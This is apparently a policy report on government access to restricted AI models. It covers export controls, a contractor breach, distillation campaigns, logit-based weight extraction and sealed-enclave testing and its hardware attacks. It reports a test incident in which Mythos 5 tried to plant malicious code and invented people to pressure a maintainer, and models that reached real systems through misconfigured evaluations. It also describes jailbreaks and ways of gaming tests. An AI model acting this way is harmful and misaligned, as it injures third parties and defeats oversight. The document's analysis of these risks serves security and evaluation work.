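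OpenAI took advantage of the dispute. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that George Osborne, a former British chancellor who led the company's talks with the Commission, wrote to offer access to a new model that could find vulnerabilities. Some of the European officials who spoke to the parliamentary committee were calmer than the politicians. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said that companies were already finding and patching their own flaws with less sophisticated AI. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the EU would secure access to Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August.

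Anthropic relented before then. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the company was about to admit ENISA to Project Glasswing. The US government blocked the offer within two weeks.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models before release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), required American agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how well models can hack. It gave the main decision to the director of the NSA, who would then set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others.

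The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model under development was covered and, if it was, give the government access for up to 30 days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. It describes the 30 days as coming before general release, but the order places them earlier, before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", so the US government would see a model before even the companies that get it early. The order doesn't mention foreign governments, but a foreign tester that counted as a trusted partner would also have to wait.

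The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The list is sensible because insider-risk rules address employees who misuse a valid login, and limits on use could keep an agency that receives a model for testing from using it for other purposes. But the order only names these protections and leaves them to be defined in the framework. The Trump administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

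The secrecy matters because the NSA both judges the models and spies on foreign networks. Anthropic engineers reportedly help the agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to confirm software flaws and coordinate patches, but it does not require testers to send the flaws they find there.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government may reasonably review such models before release. But she objects that nobody outside knows when the 30 days start, what could extend them, or what happens when they run out. She points out that the government has long published the thresholds in its export rules, such as key lengths for encryption, while keeping its methods of assessment classified.

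The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed one on Anthropic.

### The export directive of 12 June

Anthropic had by then released two newer models: Mythos 5, for selected users, and Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, for the public. On the evening of Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before sending either model abroad or letting any foreign national use it, including foreigners living in the United States.

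An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards. The government had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

Anthropic gave a different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said that the letter did not explain the concern in any detail and that it understood the jailbreak to involve Fable 5. The technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find. The company added that its staff,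 the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Still, a rule that applied only to foreigners was an odd remedy for a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use the same technique.

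#### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department uses an "is-informed" letter, as this one was, to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for something. It sends these letters fairly often to makers of chips and chip equipment about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

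The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Commerce gave. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis, but knew of no precedent for using it against all foreigners worldwide.

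Treating remote use as an export was also new. A customer who uses a model over the internet receives its answers but not its weights or source code. Commerce had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Members of Congress had introduced a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access, which suggests they thought it lacked that power.

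For foreigners inside the United States, the theory depends on a rule about "deemed exports". If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, the law can treat this as an export to China. But the rule requires a "release" of the technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release.

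Commerce's best reply would probably be that a Chinese company could gain much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights, through distillation, which means putting a huge number of questions to the model and training another model on the answers. But the Harvard essay points out that Commerce's rules don't treat giving a foreigner object code (a program in the form a computer runs) as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The distillation argument also gives little reason to exclude British government testers.

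Commerce had a firmer legal basis when it restricted the renting of AI chips in November. That rule requires a licence to supply the chips themselves, and nobody disputes that chips are exports.

#### Foreign staff and allied testers

Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The directive covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. It also cut off AISI, whose testers had helped check Fable's safeguards weeks before, and stopped ENISA from taking up the access Anthropic had just offered. In China Daily, two Chinese scholars compared the directive to Cold War tactics (Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*). An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

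The government relaxed the directive in stages. On 26 June a second letter let certain "trusted partners", all of them American, use Mythos 5, and exempted foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a liberal research institute, argues that such requests amounted to licensing, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to a company that refused. That seems a fair description of the pressure, though OpenAI was under no legal order.

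On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained available only to its approved American users while Anthropic discussed with the government which foreign partners to add. Dropping the licence requirement did not settle whether Commerce had the power to impose it.

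### August in Beijing and Brussels

By August, Chinese officials feared that the United States could use Mythos as an offensive cyber weapon, and they resented that Anthropic denied China access even for ordinary purposes, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. Reports that the NSA had used the model gave the fear some basis. The denial of access followed a policy older than Mythos, since Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services the year before. The two complaints are related, because a country that expects attacks with a flaw-finding tool would want to search its own software with it first.

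Bloomberg also reported that officials in Beijing were drafting possible responses, such as sanctions or putting American AI companies on a restricted list, in case Washington acted first. These would have done Anthropic little commercial harm, since it does not operate in China. In public, the foreign ministry spoke more generally. Caixin Global's *Business Brief (Aug. 20)* (2026) reported that the ministry objected to American pressure on other countries to choose between the two sides' AI and urged respect for every nation's "digital sovereignty".

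From 2 August, the EU's AI Office could demand access to a model if the developer's documents were insufficient or the office's expert panel raised an alarm. According to Lawfare, the office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its tests and safeguards. If the office finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or, in an extreme case, withdraw the model from the European market. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

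Under the draft rules described by Digital Watch, the Commission would have to issue a decision specifying which components it wanted and the technical means and conditions of access. A developer would then have specific terms to dispute. But the Commission could also ask for weights, and a European office that held a copy of Mythos would be an attractive target for thieves.

It is less clear how far these powers reach a model like Mythos. The AI Act regulates models that companies put on the EU market, and Anthropic had never put Mythos on general sale. The Commission would have had more leverage over Fable, which European customers could buy.

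The Commission did not have to test the point. Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that a spokesperson confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5. ENISA already had one OpenAI model built for cybersecurity work and had also received GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released a week earlier.

It is doubtful that the AI Act gave ENISA its access to Mythos 5, although The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* credited Article 55 and called the testing one of the first clear examples of the system the Act was meant to create. Article 55 sets out developers' duties, while the power to demand access comes from Article 92 and belongs to the Commission, not to ENISA. Anthropic had also agreed to admit ENISA two months before the powers took effect. It may have wanted to settle before the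 Commission could compel it, but the Commission has not said whether its pressure made the difference. Neither side has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, so outsiders can't tell whether the model's safeguards were on.

### American agencies first

While ENISA was gaining access to Mythos 5, AISI was losing its early access to newer models. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to some American organisations but not to AISI. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

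A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also told Politico that the developers were American and that reviewing their models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The claim about past policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's work in the spring, when it had early access to Mythos Preview and attacked Fable's safeguards in the same weeks as the American government. The official may have been describing what the unpublished framework had required since August.

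The security reason makes more sense. If a new model can find flaws in the software that American agencies run, a few weeks' head start gives the agencies time to patch them. But AISI is a small risk compared with the companies that receive these models early, and its staff had been finding and reporting problems for years without any known leak of a model. The delay also hurt the Americans, who lost a second team looking for dangers before release.

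AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's new model. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request also affected models the two companies had put on sale on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5. AISI could still use the public versions, but with the safeguards on and too late to influence their release.

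The White House dropped its request within weeks. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access. The newspaper attributed the change to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, as relayed by Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. The new position allows companies to share their models but doesn't require it. On 13 October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the American framework was still unpublished, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

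Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, between the request and the reversal. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as instructions for the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

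The accord probably had little to do with AISI's return, because it concerns companies' internal conduct and the only reported cause of the reversal is Narayan's lobbying. The timing fits a wider softening in Washington. On 9 October, according to The Straits Times, Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, although Trump had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety rules.

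### Did access for one government produce the other demands?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos in April. Within weeks, European politicians wanted the same access for ENISA, and a Chinese representative was asking for access in Singapore. The order of events is weak evidence that one government copied another, because all three learned about the model's hacking ability at about the same time. Anthropic advertised it, and AISI published its test results.

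AISI had regularly tested American models before release in the years before Mythos, and this set off no comparable public dispute. If one government's access were enough to produce demands from others, Brussels and Beijing had many earlier occasions to make them. The new factor in April was Mythos's hacking ability. The reasons officials gave also fit this explanation. The European politicians wrote about hacking tools, Chinese officials talked about a cyber weapon, and the Americans wanted time to secure their own systems. None of these reasons depends on AISI having had access.

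Mythos was also different because outsiders couldn't buy it. A European agency that missed the early tests of an ordinary model could become a customer a few weeks later. Anthropic's list of approved institutions therefore gave everyone else a grievance, and China's complaint about ordinary use is partly about being left off such lists. But exclusion can't fully explain the dispute, because European customers could buy Fable 5 from 1 July and ENISA still wanted Mythos 5. Fable had strong safeguards against hacking, so the agency presumably wanted the abilities they blocked.

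Competition between developers also spread access. OpenAI offered the Commission a model while Anthropic was still refusing access, and ENISA received GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. This made Anthropic's refusal look worse, even if no government cited the access another had received.

The US government already had access to Mythos through Anthropic's testing agreement with CAISI, so it had no need to copy another country's demand. Instead, it tried to delay or prevent access for other countries, and in September it targeted the institute that had tested Mythos first. A government that gains early access to a foreign model may therefore provoke the model's home government into restricting that access. This risk is separate from the risk that a third country will demand the same access.

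Fear of Mythos's hacking ability explains governments' demands for access in 2026 better than governments copying one another does, though copying may have made the demands more insistent. Copying could matter more from now on, because ENISA's access gives other governments a precedent from outside American and British institutions. The clearest sign of this would be a government citing ENISA to demand early access to a model without unusual hacking ability.

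## How AI models have leaked through people and interfaces with access

A small group of hobbyists gained access to Mythos without permission on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model, with help from someone who worked for one of the company's contractors. They were using it while officials in Brussels and Beijing were still trying to get access.

### The Mythos contractor breach

The group used a private channel on Discord, a chat service, to hunt for information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg revealed the breach on 21 April in a report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. One member had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through contract work for a company that assessed the models. The group then guessed where Mythos was hosted online from the format Anthropic had used for other models. Details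 of that format had leaked in a breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up that works with several developers.

A guessed address should not have been enough to reach a restricted model, but it was, apparently because the contractor's permission wasn't limited to the models they were supposed to evaluate. Anthropic has not published a full explanation.

The group had the model for at least two weeks. Its members still had access when Bloomberg's report came out, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* noted that CISA had not received Mythos by then.

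Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond that supplier or affected its own core systems. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), which is good evidence that the group had the model.

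The rest of the account comes from one member, who told Bloomberg that the group also had other unreleased Anthropic models and had never asked Mythos for help with hacking. The member said the group built simple websites instead, partly to avoid Anthropic's notice. The members may well have been harmless, but a spy who wanted to keep the access would also have started with ordinary requests.

David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos through the approved companies. If 2,000 people each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing or losing a login over a year, the chance that at least one of them did would be about 86%. His other conclusion, that China must already have Mythos if a random online forum could get it, is weaker because it is a guess.

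The access belonged to a private supplier that was evaluating models, as AISI and CAISI do. That evaluation access let people unknown to Anthropic use the models. No government tester was involved, so the case is not evidence of how well either institute guards its accounts.

### What a government testing copy is worth

A thief would often get more from a government tester than from an ordinary customer, because developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. According to NIST, evaluators from other agencies help with the tests and give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Each agency that joins adds expertise, but also more staff, laptops and passwords to protect.

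Someone who stole a login to such a copy could ask for a working attack on a particular program without first finding a jailbreak. That access would normally end when someone noticed and closed the account. But classified testing may require running the copy on the government's own computers, since classified networks are usually cut off from the internet, and the thief might then be able to take the weights and keep using the model.

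An accident at AISI in July 2026 shows what these copies can do. AISI was testing seven models on hacking exercises, with internet access on and the developers' filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the models took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

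AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet, so they had not escaped from their test environment. Some of the instructions were also faulty and made the exercise appear to have no legitimate solution. AISI could not tell how far the models recognized that their targets were real. Even so, a model without filters did these things without being asked, and someone who stole such a model could instruct it to do them.

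The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching these tests as they ran. An intruder typing questions through a tester's account would have looked much more like a tester.

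Private evaluators have had similar trouble. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, also running without their hacking safeguards, got into real computer systems after a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's environment gave them internet access.

#### Test questions and reports

The test questions are also worth stealing. A developer that obtained them could train its model on the answers, so that it scored well whether or not it had the ability the test was supposed to measure. The developer could also train the model to fail questions about weapons. Some questions are sensitive in themselves. If government scientists ask a model about one difficult step in making a pathogen, anyone who reads the question learns which step they think holds attackers back.

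A thief could quickly make use of a stolen report on a model's weaknesses. With a tester's notes on getting past the filters, for example, the thief could try those methods on the public version the same day. The developer can close such gaps by retraining its filters, if it knows the notes were stolen. Like Microsoft's early warnings about software flaws, the notes are most valuable before the flaws are fixed.

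#### No known break-in

As of 5 December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an outsider breaking into AISI or CAISI to reach a model, its test questions or the results. This is weak evidence that no such breach has happened. The Mythos breach became public because one of the intruders talked to a reporter, which an intelligence service would not do. Governments may also keep a breach of classified testing secret.

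Both institutes are also young. A tester with a one in five chance of a breach each year would still have about an even chance of going three years without one.

### Distillation: copying from answers alone

Someone who can't get a special copy can still learn a good deal from an ordinary account. In distillation, researchers call the model that answers the prompts the teacher and the one trained on its answers the student. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a penalty for each answer:

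$$\text{penalty} = -\sum_i \log P_{\text{student}}(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Here $t_1, t_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the teacher's answer. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 1%, that token adds 4.6 to the penalty, compared with 0.7 at 50%. Over millions of examples, the student picks up some of the teacher's patterns of reasoning and coding.

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get round its ban on Chinese-controlled companies. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba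 of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). In a September report it named seven Chinese labs, according to ClawBeat's summary, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

| Accused developer | Date of accusation | Alleged exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | More than 3.4 million |
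| MiniMax | February 2026 | More than 13 million |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | 28 million |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | 151 million in one operation |

The two Alibaba figures may overlap.

The February total averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic says that the labs went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' prompts with unrelated customers' requests. The pattern is visible only across accounts, when hundreds of them send variations of the same prompt. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. After Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

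The labs wanted more than finished answers. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to an answer, which makes better training material than the answer alone. It also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A lab can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

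The NSA and other American agencies also accused six Chinese companies of model distillation in an advisory on 8 September, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

#### The Chinese replies

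The day after the advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, writing for the state-run Global Times). After the June accusation, Chinese industry researcher Tian Feng told the same newspaper that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder", and Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment (Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

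In July, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that independent researchers saw no evidence for American claims that Moonshot had distilled its Kimi K3 model, and that some pointed to the model's own technical innovations.

The ministry is right that distillation is ordinary, and Anthropic's February post agrees, but that doesn't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says it traced these accounts through internet addresses, shared payment methods and request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It hasn't published the records, so outsiders have to trust its attribution, but its explanation is specific enough that the labs could have disputed particular points.

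It is much harder to know what the labs gained. Anthropic maintains that the labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but counts of exchanges can't show this. If the average answer had 1,000 tokens, 16 million answers would contain 16 billion tokens, while developers train large models on trillions. A small amount of good data can matter a lot late in training, but a lab still needs a capable model to start from and the chips to train it.

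A government tester's account could give a thief more than a public account would. Testers may see a model's written-out reasoning directly, while the labs had to coax it out of Claude or reconstruct it. A helpful-only copy would also provide the dangerous answers that a public model withholds. A thief could use them to train a student model without those refusals, and would still have that model after the tester's account was closed.

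### Recovering part of a model from its scores

Grey-box access makes distillation more efficient, because the student model can learn from the teacher model's probabilities for all candidate tokens. It can also reveal some of the weights. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues cheaply recovered one layer of commercial language models through the interfaces sold to customers.

They exploited the way a language model ends its calculation. Suppose its last internal state is a list of 10,000 numbers, $h$, and its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The final layer is a table of weights, $W$, which turns the state into one score per token:

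$$z = Wh$$

The model then converts the scores $z$ into probabilities. Each answer involves 100,000 scores, but they are all computed from 10,000 numbers, so they can't vary freely. An attacker who collects slightly more than 10,000 sets of scores will find that every further set is a combination of earlier ones. The number of sets collected before this happens reveals the size of $h$, which the developer may have kept secret.

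The collected scores also reveal $W$, up to a change of coordinates. For any reversible table $A$,

$$Wh = (WA)(A^{-1}h)$$

so the scores look the same whether the layer is $W$ or $WA$, and the attacker can't tell which of these versions the developer uses.

Commercial interfaces returned only the few highest-scoring tokens, but they also let customers raise the score of any token. The researchers used this to make the interfaces return the rest. Providers responded by restricting the features that made the attack possible.

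In the example, the recovered layer would have 1 billion weights, or 1% of a model with 100 billion. The attack can't simply continue into the earlier layers, because they do more than multiply by a table. It leaked design information and a small part of the model. But a tester with access to log-probabilities could collect the same kind of data, and someone could later steal it from the tester's saved results.

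White-box access makes it much easier to extract a model's weights. If a layer only multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, a tester who can see the numbers entering and leaving it can solve for every weight, given enough different inputs. The tester can then move to the next layer. This takes roughly as many numbers as there are weights, so someone monitoring the volume of outgoing data might notice.

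### Why stolen weights can't be taken back

Copying the weights file avoids all this work. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a terabyte. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it in about two and a quarter hours, and an employee could carry it out on a pocket-sized drive.

Anthropic could cancel the contractor's login, and it can ban the accounts it links to distillation. A developer can't cut off access to a stolen model file in the same way, because the thief needs no account and can pass on copies. Fixing the original later doesn't change those copies. The developer may not know about the theft, since its own file is still there.

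In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights on a public forum, and they spread too widely for Meta to recall. A single leak among people authorized to have the weights was enough to end Meta's control over them.

A stolen model loses value as newer ones overtake it, but a few months' use of one that finds unknown software flaws could do damage that lasts longer than its lead. Running a large model takes many expensive chips, which a government would have.

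In October 2026 outside researchers from Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). They saw some sales, personnel and IT data, including Slack messages. Anthropic said that it had detected some of the activity before they reported it, and that they had not reached source code or model weights. This suggests that the company keeps its weights apart from its office systems. A government that receives a copy of the weights has to maintain the same separation on its own network, and the developer has to trust that it does.

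## Testing a model without handing it over

A government can test a model without a copy of its weights. Its testers can send the model questions over the internet, get deeper access on the developer's servers, work in a supervised room at the developer's offices, or run the test inside a sealed computer that neither side can look into. These methods differ mainly in what each side has to trust.

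| Design | What the developer has to trust | What the tester has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Remote interface | The tester won't misuse the answers or lose the login | The developer is running the right model and won't keep the questions |
| Deeper access on the developer's servers | The limits on requests will stop anyone from reconstructing the weights | The internal data come from the right model, and the developer won't keep the questions |
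| Supervised room | The tester won't pass on what he remembers | The room's computers run the right model and don't record his work |
| Sealed computer | The chips, the software and whoever has the machine | The chips, the software and whoever has the machine |

In every design except the sealed computer, the developer's own systems process the test questions, so the developer can read them. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the questions, but the tester can't check whether it complies, and even an honest developer may accidentally include them in its training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test material in about half of the 31 models it examined.

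A supervised room has a clear advantage over remote access because the tester has no login for a hacker to steal. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries already use for such visits, including escorts, personnel screening and a ban on wireless connections from visitors' devices. As with Russia's reviews of source code, none of these precautions stops visitors from remembering what they see.

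### A sealed test, step by step

A sealed test uses a trusted execution environment. The chipmaker burns secret numbers into each processor, and the processor derives a private signing key from them. The chipmaker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When the sealed environment starts, the processor creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the environment holds in memory, so the computer's operator sees only scrambled data.

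Suppose a tester has 1,000 secret questions for a secret model. Under the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the test would go like this:

1. One party rents the machine and starts the sealed environment. That party can switch the machine off but can't see inside.
2. Each party sends the machine a new random number and asks for an attestation. The signed reply contains that number, which shows that the reply is fresh, and a hash (a short fingerprint) of each layer of software.
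3. Each party compares the hashes with the ones it expects. It can work these out by building the same software from public source code, since any change to the software would change its hash.
4. The developer uploads the encrypted weights and the tester uploads the encrypted questions. Only the sealed environment has the keys to decrypt them.
5. Each party reviews the code that the other wants to run, and approves it.
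6. The machine runs the test and releases only the agreed result, such as the number of dangerous answers. It then shuts down, and the temporary memory key disappears.

The code may contain secrets too, which complicates the code review. A developer might not want to show how it runs its model, but a hidden line could leak the tester's questions. The proposed solution lets each party black out parts of its code, provided the software confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list. A hidden part could multiply two tables of numbers, for instance, but couldn't open a network connection.

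A dishonest tester could still try to smuggle out some of the weights by disguising them as a score. But a score between 0 and 1,000 carries only about 10 bits of information, slightly more than a single one-byte weight.

### Is it the model that people use?

A good test result means little if the developer put a weaker model in the sealed environment. To check for this, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest comparing hashes of the weights. The sealed environment would report the hash of the model it tested. If the developer also ran its public service in sealed environments, those could report the hash of the model in use, and the two hashes should match.

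In practice, the hashes of the tested and released models often wouldn't match, because developers tend to keep adjusting a model after outsiders have tested it, and even the smallest adjustment changes the hash. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a secure record of every change, so that a tester could confirm that the released model is the tested one with only limited further training. This would be useful, but limiting the amount of training doesn't limit its effects, since a little fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals.

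A simpler check is to ask the public version some of the same questions and see whether it performs similarly. This needs no special hardware, though the public version's filters may change its answers.

This kind of comparison cannot rule out a stronger, undisclosed model that the developer runs elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies could look for signs of one, such as unexplained economic or military gains. They concede that two of the most worrying uses, AI research and hacking, may be hard to detect.

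### The trials so far

In 2024, AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for analysing data without seeing it, tried a sealed test on an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the test used GPT-2, a small public model, and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of real secrets. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and preparing and approving the test took the rest, even with everyone on the same call.

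In the trial, two organisations agreed on a sealed test and carried it out, but this didn't show that either would trust the method with anything valuable. The tester could see the model's full architecture, and the team warned that in larger clusters, the timing of messages between chips might also leak information about a model.

The first tests with real secrets on both sides took place in 2026. AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unused prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI benchmarks. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the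 weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, think the method will be especially useful for cybersecurity tests and for government testers.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. Some of Google's code for running the model was too hard to rewrite with public functions, so AVERI agreed to let it run without inspecting all of it. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system and get the same hash, because the build process uses Google's private signing keys. And Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

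The tests protected the prompts well against accidental leaks but much less against deliberate cheating by Google, which had developed the model, hosted the machine and vouched for the seal. That protection may be enough for a benchmark. The Singapore test is still a useful precedent, because a foreign government body put secret questions to an American company's model without receiving the weights.

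Sealing a model no longer slows it down much. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a speed loss of about 1–3% on a machine with up to eight Nvidia B200 chips, and 30–40% when the software was badly configured. One of the models tested had 229 billion parameters. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company, but they compared the same machine with sealing on and off, which is a fair test of speed. They did not test whether the seal was secure or measure models spread across several machines.

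### The 2025 attacks

In 2025 researchers published three physical attacks on the processors that provide these seals, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory, and used it to extract an attestation key from an Intel processor that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. They built the device mostly from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, while an earlier estimate for such equipment was about $170,000.

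Anyone with that key can sign a false attestation. The researchers ran AI software with no protection, and it still passed Nvidia's check for a sealed environment. They also extracted secret keys from a sealed environment on an AMD processor.

New software won't solve the problem. Intel has indicated that it can't change how its existing processors encrypt memory, and SecurityWeek reported that software and firmware updates can't fix Battering RAM either. The weakness came from a design choice to protect more memory with weaker encryption. Intel's older sealed environments had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes, far too little for a large AI model, while the newer ones can protect a terabyte. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a wider trend of giving up resistance to physical attacks for speed.

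Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement, says the product isn't meant to prevent such attacks, and AMD takes the same position. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's system, states the assumption that whoever physically hosts the machine won't attack the chip. This is reasonable for most customers, because a cloud company would lose a great deal of business if someone caught it wiring devices into its servers. Some users have responded to TEE.fail by accepting attestations only from processors they know to be in secure data centres.

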